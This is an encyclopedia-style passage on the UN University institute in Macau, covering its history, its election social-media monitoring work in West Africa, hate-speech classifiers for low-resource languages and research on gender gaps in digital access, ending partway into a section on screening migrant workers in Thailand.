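# The United Nations University Institute in Macau: digital technology for development and peacebuilding, and the move to AI governance

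## The institute in Macau and its turn to development research, 1991–2018

The United Nations University (UNU), based in Tokyo, is a network of research institutes that serves as the academic arm of the United Nations. The UNU Institute in Macau (UNU Macau) is the network's institute for digital technology. It opened in 1992 as a centre for software engineering. UNU relaunched it in 2015 to study computing and society, with attention to poor and conflict-affected countries, and its work has since moved towards artificial intelligence (AI).

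Much of the institute's work falls under ICT4D (information and communication technology for development). This is the study and practice of using phones, computers, the internet and the services that run on them for social, economic and political development in poorer countries. Geoff Walsham's *ICT4D Research* traces the academic field to the mid-1980s. Researchers in the field have never agreed on what "development" means. Some look at income and growth, while others follow the economist Amartya Sen and ask how much freedom people have to lead the kinds of life they value. Walsham also reports a complaint that much of the literature confuses ICT in developing countries with ICT for development. A study of how a bank in a poor country installs new software, for example, is about ICT for development only if it also examines whether the software improves people's lives.

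In practice, a UNU institute needs a host that is willing to pay for it. The UN General Assembly adopted the university's charter in December 1973, and UNU is an autonomous organ of the Assembly, but it gets no money from the regular UN budget. According to the Board of Auditors in the United Nations' *Financial report and audited financial statements* (2019), it is funded by voluntary contributions from host governments, foundations and other bodies, and by income from an endowment.

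### Software engineers for developing countries

According to UNU Macau's thirtieth-anniversary book (2024), two scoping studies between 1987 and 1989 concluded that an institute for computing in developing countries would be useful to the UN and its member states. On 12 March 1991 UNU signed the founding agreements in Macau with the territory's Governor and the governments of Portugal, which administered Macau until December 1999, and China, which then took it back. The initial endowment was US$20 million, according to an early UNU account, with a pledge to raise it to US$30 million from other sources. The International Institute for Software Technology (UNU-IIST) opened in July 1992. The Macau authorities supplied its premises and subsidised housing for its visiting fellows. Since March 1999 it has occupied the Casa Silva Mendes, a 1905 house that once belonged to the writer and art collector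 Manuel da Silva Mendes.

According to Bowen's *Beijing takes the software pearl in Macau's crown* (1999), the institute's staff specialised in formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and design a program and so reduce errors before anyone writes the code. Each year the institute brought in researchers, lecturers and software engineers from developing countries as fellows. Fellows usually took a few short, intensive courses and then studied a topic of their choice with a tutor, typically as part of a larger project. Many counted the work towards a postgraduate degree at home. The staff also taught similar courses in Africa, Asia, the former Soviet Union and Eastern and Central Europe. Where a country had no undergraduate degree in computer science, they could help write the first curriculum.

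Jonathan Bowen, a lecturer at the University of Reading, had just spent the summer at the institute and wrote as an admirer. His article is good evidence of what UNU-IIST taught, but it gives no evidence of whether the fellows' countries benefited. The training was meant to support development, although the institute's research was about software.

In 2010, the institute set out to change that with a five-year plan to apply ICT to problems of sustainable development. Its board reviewed the plan in September 2011 (International Institute for Sustainable Development [IISD], 2011). Research now had four themes: education, governance, health and poverty. The institute also expected to start a PhD programme on ICT and sustainable development in January 2012. It therefore turned to development about five years before the relaunch that is usually credited with the change.

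The institute's electronic government group, which advised governments on putting public services online, grew out of a project for Macau's administration between 2004 and 2006. It became a centre in 2007 and an official programme of UNU-IIST in 2010. In July 2014 the group moved to Guimarães in Portugal and became a separate UNU unit, UNU-EGOV. A new director arrived in Macau half a year later.

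### Michael Best and the village kiosks

Michael L. Best trained as a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and received a doctorate from the MIT Media Laboratory in 2000. Best's CV lists development work soon afterwards, first as founding head of the Media Lab's eDevelopment group and then, from 2001 to 2002, as director of Media Lab Asia, which had research centres in five Indian cities and a budget of $6 million. From December 2004 Best taught international affairs and computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) and ran a laboratory on technology and international development. Best also co-founded *Information Technologies and International Development*, one of the field's main journals. In the current version of the CV, Best also claims three decades of experience in AI, beginning with an undergraduate thesis. UNU's 2015 announcement of the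 appointment did not mention AI.

An early project, Sustainable Access in Rural India, seems to have shaped Best's view of the field more than most. It put internet kiosks, or telecentres, into villages in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. In *Sustainability Failures of Rural Telecenters*, Best and Kumar (2008) followed up to 100 of these kiosks in more than 50 villages. Private owners had opened 36 of them between November 2001 and February 2004, and 32 of those had closed by May 2005. A local non-governmental organisation (NGO) ran another 42 in the same area, and most of those stayed open, so it is hard to attribute the closures to conditions in the villages.

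Of the operators Best and Kumar interviewed, 85% named money as a major reason the private kiosks closed. But the best predictor of how long a kiosk lasted was the operator's satisfaction with n-Logue Communications, a start-up that had grown out of the project and gave the kiosks technical and institutional support. Kiosks with satisfied operators stayed open about a year longer on average.

In a summer-school lecture, *Why (and wherefore) ICT's for Development*, Best (2010) presented a regression on the number of days that 26 kiosks stayed open. Holding the other factors constant, support from n-Logue was associated with 327 extra days, having an operator other than the owner with 218, and having an owner with earlier computer training with 212, though the last two estimates are less certain. The gap between actual and expected profit had no detectable effect. This is surprising given what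 the operators said, but 26 kiosks are too few to rule out an effect of profit. An owner whose kiosk is failing also has reason to be unhappy with the company behind it, so some of the dissatisfaction may be a result of failure rather than its cause.

Villagers could apply for government documents through some of the kiosks. By the estimates in Best's lecture, this service cut the cost of a birth certificate from 60–250 rupees to 35 rupees, and the wait from 3–7 days to 2–3 days. A village with such a kiosk sent in about five more applications for birth certificates per 1,000 people than it would have without one, and about three more for old-age pensions. Best lists the later end of the electronic government services among the causes of failure, along with the lack of lasting institutional partners and unequal treatment of kiosks by the programme's managers. Kumar and Best, in *Social Impact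 and Diffusion of Telecenter Use*, found that only a fairly small share of village households used the centres, well over a year after they had opened.

At a forum at Harvard in September 2009, Best argued more broadly that most ICT4D projects fail, and that the real problem is that nobody learns from the failures, according to Global Voices' live report of the talk, *Harvard forum what do we need to know* (2009). Best caricatured computer scientists as building a gadget, taking it to Ghana, asking ten people about it and reporting that nine liked it. Computer scientists were considering holding their own conference, which Best thought was a really bad idea. Best wanted researchers to read each other's disciplines, stop fetishizing technology, find funders who would wait longer than the usual 18 months, and agree on shared problems and ways of evaluating projects. David Malone, who would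 be Rector of UNU when it hired Best, took part in the same discussion.

In the subtitle of his published essay, *Understanding Our Knowledge Gaps* (2010), Best asked whether there is an ICT4D field and whether anyone wants one. He proposed four shared problems, modelled on David Hilbert's list of open questions for mathematicians: computing after conflict, interface design for users in developing countries, appliances, and sustainability. In *Research in ICT4D*, Peña-López (2010) accepted these topics but thought sustainability belonged inside the others. He added a second list, drawn from the social sciences and organised by where people use the technology: health, economic development, education and governance. UNU-IIST's plan of the same year listed almost exactly the same areas, but the institute would soon more closely resemble Best's list, which started from the technology and from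 war.

Other scholars were also worried about the state of the field. Best's lecture cites a 2009 review by Araba Sey of 80 papers, 80% of which were case studies. The research designs were weak, and the papers often concluded that projects had fallen short. Walsham found that many papers at the field's main conferences in 2010 and 2012 offered no theory of development, and that people tended to attend sessions in their own discipline. Silvia Masiero of the University of Oslo later asked whether anyone should still be doing ICT4D research, and answered yes, provided that researchers question the field's original assumptions.

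### The relaunch as UNU-CS

Best became director in Macau on 17 January 2015, on leave from Georgia Tech. UNU (2015) announced that a new Institute on Computing and Society (UNU-CS) had superseded UNU-IIST and would train computer and social scientists together and do research useful to policymakers. In a farewell interview, UNU Macau's *End of an Era*, Best recalled that the entire staff at the start had been "just me and one finance person". The staff was presumably so small partly because the electronic government group had left.

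The new institute planned three laboratories:

- The Digital Peace Lab would work on ICT for peacebuilding, crisis response and the protection of displaced people.
- The Gender Tech Lab would work on technology for women's empowerment and for development led by communities.
- The Small Data Lab would help people collect and use local data that they trusted, and feed that data into global datasets.

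Education, health and poverty, three of the four themes of 2010, were no longer headings. The new headings followed the director's own research. At Georgia Tech, Best had studied phones and reconciliation in Liberia and the monitoring of African elections through social media. Best had also published on gender and computer use in rural South India in 2007, and gave a conference paper on small data and sustainable development in 2015. It is less clear whether the labs ever worked as three separate units. Best's CV lists the programmes of those years as gender and technology, computing and peacekeeping, and human migration, but not small data.

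Best wanted the institute to put about two-thirds of its effort into research and one-third into policy, and thought on leaving that it had broadly done so. No figures for staff time or spending support this estimate. The balance between research and policy varies among UNU institutes.

The figures for the institute's size also come from Best. The CV gives an annual budget of $4 million, when UNU as a whole spent about $108 million a year, and lists over 50 staff and researchers whom Best recruited, hired and supervised. That figure most likely counts everyone who came through in three and a half years, since the farewell interview describes a core set of researchers, a small administrative team and a stream of visitors. The CV also lists a multi-million-dollar construction and renovation project. When Best left, the renovation of the laboratory space had not begun. It was due to start "very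 soon", with money from the Macau Foundation, so Best must have worked mainly on the planning, which involved choosing the architect, overseeing the design and the selection of contractors, and dealing with the licensing authorities. A planned series of public lectures had not started either.

Best returned to Georgia Tech when his leave ended in August 2018. UNU made a transitional arrangement and began a worldwide search for a successor.

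By then the institute was using a third name, UNU Institute in Macau, and it is unclear how far UNU-CS had ever been a new body. UNU's announcement of January 2015 dated its establishment to 2014, while UNU's evaluation plan gave 2015. The institute itself counts from 1992, when, according to UNU Macau, UNU-IIST opened with the support of China, Portugal and Macau. The founding name is also still in use. The institute's current self-description, UNU Macau's *Digital Technologies for Sustainable Development*, gives International Institute for Software Technology as the full name and "UNU Institute in Macau" as the short form. A recent news item, UNU Macau's *The United Nations University International Institute for Software Technology Hosts Delegation* (2026), uses it too. UNU probably changed the programme, staff and label in 2015 but kept the institute of 1991 in existence.

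Nearly everything known about the UNU-CS years comes from UNU or from Best. The closest thing to an independent check is the UN auditors' report of July 2018, in the United Nations' *Financial report and audited financial statements* (2018). The auditors visited Tokyo and Putrajaya in Malaysia, not Macau, and did not judge anyone's research. They examined how often outside experts reviewed UNU's institutes, which UNU's strategic plan required every four or five years. The last review for UNU-CS dated from 1997, eighteen years before the relaunch, so it had examined the old software institute. UNU had planned the next review for 2018.

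The United Nations auditors were also worried about funding across the network. Voluntary contributions to the institutes had fallen from $43.3 million in 2014, enough to cover all their expenses, to $25.4 million in 2017, enough to cover a third. The auditors did not publish a separate figure for Macau. UNU accepted their recommendation of regular reviews, but added that these might be delayed when an institute changed director. Macau's director left the following month. No results of the review planned for 2018 appear to be public, nor does any other outside evaluation of UNU-CS under Best.

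## Phones, reconciliation and election monitoring, 2006–2017

The institute's work on elections began in Best's laboratory at Georgia Tech, which had earlier studied phones and reconciliation in Liberia. Two civil wars in Liberia between 1989 and 2003 killed about 250,000 people and displaced nearly a third of the population. They also destroyed the fixed-line telephone network, so after the wars Liberians had only mobile phones.

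### Phones and video in Liberia

Best, Smyth and colleagues, in *Uses of Mobile Phones in Post-Conflict Liberia* (2010), asked 85 phone users what their phones meant to them. They stopped passers-by on a street corner in Monrovia, the capital, and in busy parts of 13 towns and villages. After discarding 14 incomplete responses from Monrovia, they had 49 urban and 36 rural participants. They took a "uses and gratifications" approach, examining what people do with a medium and what they get out of it, including pleasure and status. They used Q methodology, in which participants sort statement cards from "describes me least" to "describes me best" and researchers use statistical analysis to group people who sorted them alike.

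The urban users fell into four groups, which valued the phone mainly for productivity, contact with friends and family, business or security. The rural groups were harder to label. One clearly valued the phone for business and another consisted of technology enthusiasts, but the other two mixed several uses, perhaps because many rural people had more than one occupation. One phone company manager described the phone as a lifeline for rural users and a lifestyle for urban ones. Rural users firmly rejected the statement "My mobile phone is stylish", and many scoffed at it.

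The most striking result was the emphasis on security. Rural participants described calling for help during a robbery or carrying a phone to deter sexual violence. When one operator considered ending free late-night calls, customers objected that late at night was when they most needed to call in an emergency. Best and colleagues found more emphasis on security than Jonathan Donner had found in Rwanda with nearly the same cards, and suggested that Liberia's more recent war might explain the difference. But Donner had interviewed small business owners in Kigali rather than passers-by, and the urban security group in Liberia had only four people. Q methodology is good at identifying distinct points of view, but it does not measure how common they are.

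The survey also excluded anyone who could not read the cards. The Mobile Story Exchange System (MOSES), a portable video kiosk, was meant for those people. Liberians could use it to record their own stories and watch other people's, guided by a cartoon figure and using pictures and speech but no text. According to Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar who took notes on a talk by Best in 2009, the team tested early versions on Liberians living in Atlanta, partly in a Liberian restaurant, before taking them to Liberia. Inexperienced users struggled with nested menus, so the team let them scan across the videos instead. Liberians in Atlanta loved the voice of a radio personality, but a demobilised man from a poor district near Monrovia could not understand it, and the team had to find another speaker.

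By then thousands of people had taken part and recorded hundreds of videos. *Rich digital media as a tool in post-conflict truth and reconciliation* (2011) describes an evaluation in which more than 100 people in Monrovia filled in a questionnaire before and after using a digital media system. The questionnaire measured self-efficacy, their sense of being able to deal with stressful situations. Scores rose among those whose system focused on truth and reconciliation, but not in a control group. According to Zuckerman, Best said in the 2009 talk that the gain was 25% compared with people who had used rich media on other subjects. That figure may not match the final analysis published two years later.

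The control group makes this stronger evidence than most ICT4D projects of the time had. It suggests that the subject of the videos mattered, not just the novelty of the machine. The link to reconciliation is weaker. According to the paper, people need self-efficacy before they can tell the truth or forgive, but a higher score on the questionnaire does not show that someone has forgiven. Questionnaires taken before and after a session also cannot show whether the effect lasts.

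### How a tracking centre works

Best gave the talk at a workshop in Abuja, Nigeria. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, had paid for the workshop to help its Nigerian grantees use technology. The foundation recalls that most of them wanted to talk about the coming elections. In 2009 it gave Georgia Tech a grant to develop a tool for citizen observers. Best and Thomas Smyth, a PhD student, wrote the software, called Aggie.

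Aggie only gathers posts. People do most of the remaining work in a Social Media Tracking Centre, a room of volunteers who monitor an election around the clock. Moreno, Garrison and Bhat, in *WhatsApp for Monitoring and Response during Critical Events* (2017), describe how the work moves through it:

1. The organisers choose keywords, hashtags, news feeds and public Facebook pages. Aggie collects the matching posts, each of which becomes a report.
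2. Trackers filter and read the reports. When they find something that someone could act on, they create an incident, which describes an event at a specific time and place.
3. A veracity team asks the author of the post for more information and looks for confirmation in traditional media or from partners on the ground.
4. An escalation team sends verified incidents to the centre's partners, and may also publish a correction or confirmation.
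5. Members of the centre who sit inside partner bodies, such as the electoral commission, pass the incidents on and help officials respond.

The last step matters because a verified report is of little use unless it reaches someone who can send a ballot box or a police car.

### Nigeria, Liberia and Ghana, 2011–2012

The first centre operated in Nigeria on every election weekend in April 2011. Volunteers from the civic group Enough is Enough Nigeria set it up with Georgia Tech, using money from the Yar'Adua Foundation in Abuja, according to AAPW's *New Media and Governance Tools and Trends* (2023). Other volunteers had been working inside the electoral commission since mid-March.

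A centre followed in Liberia later that year. Smyth told Georgia Tech's news service that professional observers were reluctant to use the technology formally because they feared unreliable citizen reports would taint their data. *Tweet to trust* (2013), a qualitative study of the two elections, reached more positive conclusions. Participants suggested that social media made up for a lack of information, which increased transparency and reduced tension. The paper also found "encouraging signs" that monitoring could produce good information, and concluded that it could help build public trust if civil society groups coordinated well enough. These findings rest on what participants believed. The claim of reduced tension is hard to assess for Nigeria, where about 1,000 people died in violence after the 2011 vote, although tension might have been worse without social media.

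For Ghana's election in December 2012, the UK's Department for International Development (DFID) paid Enough is Enough and Georgia Tech to adapt the system. The Ghanaian organisation Penplusbytes ran the monitoring centre, where about 30 volunteers worked in shifts for 48 hours, reviewing more than 250,000 posts and recording 350 incidents, according to DFID's *X Factor, Twitter and Ghana's democracy* (2012). The centre had representatives in the electoral commission and at police headquarters. On the afternoon of election day, the volunteers saw a surge in posts about faulty equipment as biometric voter registration machines failed at some polling stations. DFID's staff member was enthusiastic about the centre but noted that only 10–15% of Ghanaians had internet access, and saw it as a supplement to observers at polling stations.

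Best and Amanda Meng also used the collected posts for research. They compared Twitter discussion in Nigeria in 2011, Ghana in 2012 and Kenya in 2013, and found that the winning candidate's policy material was the most discussed each time. The headline of Georgia Tech's *Social Media Dialogue Predicts Election Outcome* (2015) overstates this finding, because a pattern in three elections whose results were already known is far from enough to show that Twitter discussion can predict another.

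Best discussed these deployments at a conference in Cape Town in 2013, while the developers were working on a new version of the system, according to HumanIPO's *African election social media monitoring to get upgrade*. *Lessons in Social Election Monitoring* (Smyth, Meng and colleagues, 2016) draws lessons from five years of the work. They concern the choice of sources, collaboration with other election groups, the balance between human and automated analysis, the differing needs of partners and the value of falsification, presumably including the exposure of false rumours. Its co-authors included Best, who was by then in Macau, and Andrés Moreno of UNU-CS.

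### Ghana's 2016 election

In January 2016, Penplusbytes asked UNU-CS to support another centre. This deployment is the best documented, and it was the institute's own work, although a Georgia Tech researcher also helped to manage it. The centre ran from the morning of 6 December, the day before the vote, until the evening of 8 December. It had one representative in the electoral commission, one in the national election security task force and two in a coalition of domestic observers.

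Penplusbytes particularly wanted Aggie to read WhatsApp messages, but WhatsApp, which many Ghanaians used, had no public interface for outside software. Moreno and colleagues worked around this by logging the centre's account into WhatsApp's website on a laptop and forwarding the browser's pop-up notifications to Aggie. The notifications contained text but no photographs, video or audio. They also stopped for any conversation that someone had opened on the laptop, so the team leader had to restrict access to the laptop. The account joined 35 WhatsApp groups, most of them about the election.

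| Source | Reports attached to incidents | Reports collected | Collected for each one attached |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| News feeds | 4 | 474 | 119 |
| WhatsApp | 18 | 2,804 | 156 |
| Twitter | 535 | 249,556 | 466 |
| Facebook | 27 | 47,683 | 1,766 |
| All sources | 584 | 300,517 | 515 |

Monitors read 226,405 of the reports, about three-quarters, and created 184 incidents. They attached roughly one report in 515 to an incident, so the method requires a lot of reading. Most of the other reports were irrelevant or contained nothing to act on, which does not mean they were false.

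Fifteen of the incidents had WhatsApp messages attached, and ten of these came only from WhatsApp. Moreno and colleagues say that monitors escalated four of those ten, but also that they escalated ten of the 15. These counts conflict, because four WhatsApp-only incidents and the other five would make at most nine. The smaller count may leave out incidents that the centre only published on its website. Monitors found seven of the 15 incidents true and three false, and did not establish the truth of the other five.

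WhatsApp added incidents that the centre would otherwise have missed, but the centre made poor use of it. When the researchers later classified the messages, they found 55 that were actionable or added important details to an actionable message. Monitors had attached only 11 of these to incidents. Some of the others may have described events the centre already knew about from other sources. But Aggie also showed each message in isolation and gave messages to trackers in batches of 15, so parts of one conversation could go to different people. Nobody was assigned to answer WhatsApp messages, and one volunteer avoided them because she did not know how to follow them up.

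The clearest success involved a single voter, a woman who wrote that polling officials would not let her proxy vote for her. The team leader contacted the centre's representative at the electoral commission, and the commission's public relations officer eventually worked with the woman's husband to resolve the problem.

Few people saw the centre's corrections of false reports. Its website had 264 unique visitors while the centre was running, and its Twitter account had 486 followers six weeks later. The electoral commission, which had 22,200 followers, published some corrections that reached more people. For most other incidents, Moreno and colleagues could not tell what happened after escalation, because the partners gave little feedback. The incidents also seem to have been minor. The Ghanaian deployment is therefore evidence that information reached officials, but not that it prevented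 violence.

### Did monitoring save lives in Nigeria?

The strongest claim for the method comes from Nigeria in 2011. According to the MacArthur Foundation, Aggie's team heard that attackers had reached a hostel for female students at a polytechnic in Zaria, in Kaduna State, where most of that year's deaths occurred. The team alerted the Office of the National Security Adviser, which immediately sent rescuers who saved several of the students.

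The story is plausible, and a centre with contacts in government should be able to do this. But the foundation that tells it had funded Aggie, and gives no timeline or account from the rescuers. According to the Yar'Adua Foundation, the National Security Adviser had set up a hotline for reports of violence, so officials may have had other warnings. Even if the alert was decisive, one rescue is little evidence of how many attacks the monitors missed or how many false alarms they passed on.

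For the 2015 election, the Yar'Adua Foundation expanded Aggie into the Content Aggregation System for Elections (CASE), which also took reports from registered observers by text message and app. MacArthur credits CASE with escalating 1,542 critical incidents and supplying up to 30% of the verifiable reports that the government's election crisis centre handled. These figures suggest that officials used the system, but they do not show what difference it made to them.

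DFID commissioned a separate study of Twitter during that election from the British think tank Demos. The study was not entirely independent, because DFID had also helped to fund CASE. For *Social Media for Election Communication and Monitoring in Nigeria*, Bartlett, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2015) collected 13.6 million tweets from 1.38 million users and trained software to sort them. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses relevant posts or picks irrelevant ones; a perfect score is 1. The software scored 0.82 at finding tweets about violence in general, but only 0.57 at finding those about electoral violence. These scores measure how closely the software matched a human reader. The researchers did not try to establish whether the tweets were true.

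Coverage was also uneven, because men and educated young people were more likely to use social media and the north had less internet access than the south. To see what Twitter missed, Bartlett and colleagues took 15 prominent incidents that observers had sent to CASE and looked for them among the tweets. They found seven, fewer than half, although they write in their summary that most CASE incidents were on Twitter. They then looked in CASE for 15 events from Twitter and found one. CASE's focus on polling stations partly explains the mismatch, but of five tweets about polling, only one matched a CASE report. In the northern state of Sokoto, CASE had 76 reports of violence, while the tweets yielded 11 distinct incidents. But hundreds of people tweeted about the kidnapping of the governor's brother, which was not in CASE.

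The samples of 15 are small, and it is often unclear whether two short reports describe the same event. Still, they suggest that monitors who rely on either source alone will miss a good deal, and that it is risky to treat the number of tweets as a measure of violence. Bartlett and colleagues could not test whether monitoring prevented violence, so the claim about lives saved still rests mainly on the case of the hostel in Zaria.

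The electoral commission was also slow to respond. It usually took two to four hours to deny a rumour, and in one district it answered only one of 51 distinct reports of violence and malpractice.

### Teaching software to find hate speech

Volunteers had to read hundreds of posts for each one they used, so Moreno and colleagues suggested that machine learning could help filter the posts. Best's laboratory at Georgia Tech later tried this for hate speech in languages with few examples for software to learn from.

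For *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2022), Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues worked remotely with eight paid volunteers in Myanmar before the 2020 election, all native Burmese speakers interested in politics. The volunteers helped choose which Facebook pages to collect posts from and write the labelling rules, which lawyers in Yangon then reviewed. The team downloaded posts that contained any of 158 known hate terms and, after removing duplicates and very short posts, labelled 5,646 of them. Fewer than 4% were hate speech, so a filter that relied only on these terms would have been wrong about nearly all the posts it flagged.

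During training, agreement between pairs of volunteers rose from 69% to 93%. This figure overstates their reliability, because two people who marked every post as harmless would agree perfectly. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.69, which rose to 0.92 with oversampling, a method that repeats the rare hateful examples to balance the data. If the researchers repeated posts before setting some aside for testing, the test set may have included copies of training posts, so 0.69 is the safer figure. On fresh Facebook posts, the volunteers found that the classifier flagged harmless posts that contained typical hate terms and missed hateful posts that did not. It seems to have relied heavily on keywords.

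Labelling thousands of posts had produced only about 225 hateful examples. In *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation*, Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues (2023) therefore tried to generate more, in Hindi and Vietnamese. They machine-translated hateful English posts, and in a second version also replaced the American targets with local ones from a table that native speakers had helped compile. Finally, they gave BLOOM, an open-source language model, five real hateful posts at a time and had it write a sixth.

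The Hindi classifier scored 0.845 with 100 real hateful posts and 450 harmless ones. Adding 350 posts with substituted targets raised the score to 0.860, while adding real hateful posts raised it to as much as 0.885. In Vietnamese, the substituted posts lowered the score from 0.643 at every step, and BLOOM's posts improved it only once, to 0.645. These scores are averages of three runs, so differences this small may be noise.

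Khullar and colleagues also tested the Hindi classifiers on posts from another source, which mixed Hindi with English. This test was closer to a real election, where platforms and slang keep changing. The score without synthetic posts fell to 0.51, about the same as guessing. Adding BLOOM's posts raised it to 0.52 at most, and the other two methods lowered it to below 0.47. They concluded that people who know the local context would need to keep updating the table of targets.

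## Digital inclusion research, 2015–2022

Social media monitoring of African elections mainly reached people who were already online. The institute in Macau also studied the people such methods miss, through research on digital inclusion, which is people's ability to reach, afford and use digital technology and benefit from it safely, whatever their sex, income or status. A country can have many mobile subscriptions without achieving this. Indonesia had 174 for every 100 inhabitants in 2017, so some people must have held several, but in 2016 only 52% of Indonesian women owned a phone, compared with 64% of men.

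### Women's access to phones and the internet

The Indonesian figures come from *Taking Stock* (2019), edited by Araba Sey and Nancy Hafkin. The institute produced it for EQUALS, a partnership that aims to close the digital gap between women and men by 2030. UNU founded EQUALS in 2016 with UN Women, the International Trade Centre, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies) and GSMA, the mobile operators' association. Sey, then a researcher in Macau, led the partnership's research group.

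Fifty-three researchers contributed. The institute's own team wrote the first part, a review of official statistics, academic studies and reports by companies and other bodies, mostly as of June 2018. Members of the research group and invited authors wrote the independent chapters of the second part. Most of the figures therefore come from other sources, which the institute compiled, showing where data were missing.

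GSMA's estimates for low- and middle-income countries show that access to digital technology does not guarantee inclusion. Women were 10% less likely than men to own a mobile phone and 26% less likely to use the internet on one. In the countries covered by a World Bank survey, they were 33% less likely to use mobile money, which lets people pay and save by phone. The gap was wider for more useful services. Ownership also matters, because a woman who borrows a relative's phone counts as a user but does not control when she has it or who reads her messages.

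Sey and Hafkin's contributors also discuss a "third-level" divide, in which people with similar internet access and habits get different benefits from being online. Research on this divide was at an early stage, and nobody had yet developed indicators of it that countries could collect.

The gender gap in internet use has persisted as more people have come online. In 2017, about 250 million fewer women than men were online. By 2025 the difference was about 280 million, according to ITU's *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap* (2025), with 77% of men and 71% of women using the internet. The share of women online divided by the share of men was 0.92, the same as in 2019. The absolute gap can grow while this ratio stays the same because more people of both sexes are online.

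The latest estimates, from ITU (2026), are 79% of men and 74% of women, a ratio of 0.94. ITU counts ratios from 0.98 to 1.02 as parity. It revises its estimates for earlier years with each release, so some of the apparent improvement since 2025 may come from better data.

There has been more progress on mobile internet use. Women in low- and middle-income countries are now 12% less likely than men to use it, according to GSMA figures reported in PR Newswire's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). That is less than half the gap reported in *Taking Stock*, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain because GSMA's earlier estimates relied on a model for countries it had not surveyed.

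### Skills, jobs and women in AI

In 49 countries with ITU data, 3.5% of women and 7.8% of men reported that they could write a computer program. The gap was widest in rich countries such as Luxembourg (12.7 percentage points) and Iceland (11.9). It was almost nil in Zimbabwe (0.3), but a gap in percentage points is bound to be small where hardly anyone programs. Brunei is a better example of equality, since 17% of women there said they could program and the gap was zero. The data are self-reported, and several studies have found that men tend to overrate their digital skills while women underrate theirs.

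On average, women held fewer than 35% of jobs in ICT and related professions. By the institute's own count in June 2018, women headed the ICT ministry in 28 of 203 countries and the telecommunications regulator in 25. In North America and Europe, women left science and engineering jobs at up to twice the rate of men. Researchers disagree about whether family demands or discrimination at work explain this.

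A small study by Michael Madaio and Sey, also in *Taking Stock*, looked at what happens when access is nearly equal. Anyone with a connection can join the websites where programmers share code, answer each other's questions and enter contests. Recruiters look at these contributions, so taking part can lead to a job. Madaio and Sey analysed surveys that three of the sites had released, and compared them with an estimate that women make up nearly 20% of software developers:

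| Website | Respondents | Women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stack Overflow | about 100,000 | 4% |
| GitHub | 5,500 | 2% |
| HackerRank | 25,000 | 16% |

Women on Stack Overflow were more likely than men to read without posting, and women on GitHub were less likely than men to contribute code. Women and men on GitHub were about equally interested in contributing to open-source projects in future, but the women thought they were less likely to do so. Something other than a lack of interest seems to hold them back, though the surveys cannot show what. The GitHub comparison included only about 110 women, and people who answer a website's survey may not be typical of its users.

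Michael Best and Dhaval Modi contributed a one-page case study with a similar headcount for AI. They took a 2018 list of 100 promising AI start-ups and identified the sex of the senior executives at 95 of them. Women held 18% of these posts. Two companies had equal numbers of women and men, none had a female majority, and one in five had no women in senior posts. Best and Modi also counted the AI faculty at 18 of the 20 top-ranked American graduate programmes. On average, 22% were women, ranging from 8% at the University of Pennsylvania to 43% at Harvard.

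Best and Modi wanted more women in the field because they agreed with the researcher Kate Crawford that AI reflects the values of its makers. Their counts establish the imbalance but do not test whether more women would lead to different systems. The counts also cover American universities and start-ups in rich countries and China, so they show little about the places the institute was set up to study. The byline lists both authors under UNU-CS, although Best had returned to Georgia Tech before publication and the list of contributors gives that affiliation for him.

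A separate chapter on gender bias in AI predicted that ICT4D researchers would routinely work on AI within a few years, which proved accurate for the institute itself.

### Who is missing from the data

Sey and Hafkin found that the evidence was very incomplete. Only 40 economies had separate figures for women's and men's phone ownership. For computer use, 78 did, but only six of those were in Africa. Few countries had figures for enough years to show a trend, and nobody systematically collected official data on online harassment and other harms. Most statistics also divided people only into male and female, which hides the position of poor or disabled women, for example. Research on the causes of the gender gaps was sometimes contradictory even within one country, and Sey and Hafkin concluded that no single strategy would close them.

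Mamello Thinyane, another researcher at the institute, approached the same problem by starting with individuals. The UN's member states track their progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets for 2030, with statistics mostly collected by governments. People missing from these statistics are easily left out of policies too. In *Small Data and Sustainable Development* (2017), Thinyane proposed putting individuals at the centre, as people who use and benefit from data as well as generate it. "Small data" in this sense is the opposite of the big data that governments and companies gather about people from above, often with the risk of surveillance.

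Mamello Thinyane's 2018 report used case studies to examine how citizens take part in the Sustainable Development Goals. It argued for indicators that communities choose and monitor themselves. For example, a national survey might record whether a village has a clinic, while the villagers would rather know how often a nurse is there. If they keep that record, they can take it to the local authority. They also have to decide who owns the data and who may see it, which the report treats as part of the same problem. According to UNU's *Report on Engaging Citizens for Sustainable Development from a Data Perspective*, better data could help ensure that nobody is left behind, or could exclude the same people again.

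UNU's *SDG3 Brochure* describes a completed project that applied citizen-generated data to the health goal, with tools for people to monitor, produce and use their own data. The institute also joined a task team on citizen-generated data at the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that supports governments, companies and civil society.

This work is in tension with *Taking Stock*, in which Sey and Hafkin wanted standard definitions so that they could compare countries. Indicators that each village chooses will fit the village better but are hard to add up. The two approaches can complement each other if national statisticians are willing to use local records that do not match their own.

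The 2018 report came out of the Small Data Lab, so at least one of the three laboratories planned in 2015 operated under its own name. The lab later became a programme on data and sustainable development. Mamello Thinyane led both the programme and the Smart Citizen Cyber Resilience project, which aimed to help citizens and civil society groups withstand cyberattacks and other incidents, according to UNU's *Mamello Thinyane*. The project shared the lab's concern with individuals, and it bears on inclusion because people who depend on digital services are not safely included if they cannot recover from an attack.

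### Screening migrant workers in Thailand

Ordinary data collection tends to miss people such as low-skilled migrants and sex workers. The institute's researchers met both groups through Apprise, a phone app that helps to identify victims of forced labour and human trafficking. Hannah Thinyane led the project with the Mekong Club, a Hong Kong anti-trafficking organisation. The charities Humanity United and the Freedom Fund funded the research in Thailand. Migrants make up an estimated 90% of the workforce in Thailand's seafood industry, according to Thinyane's *Screening Migrant Workers in Thailand with New Technology* (2019), and many face unfair recruitment and poor working conditions.

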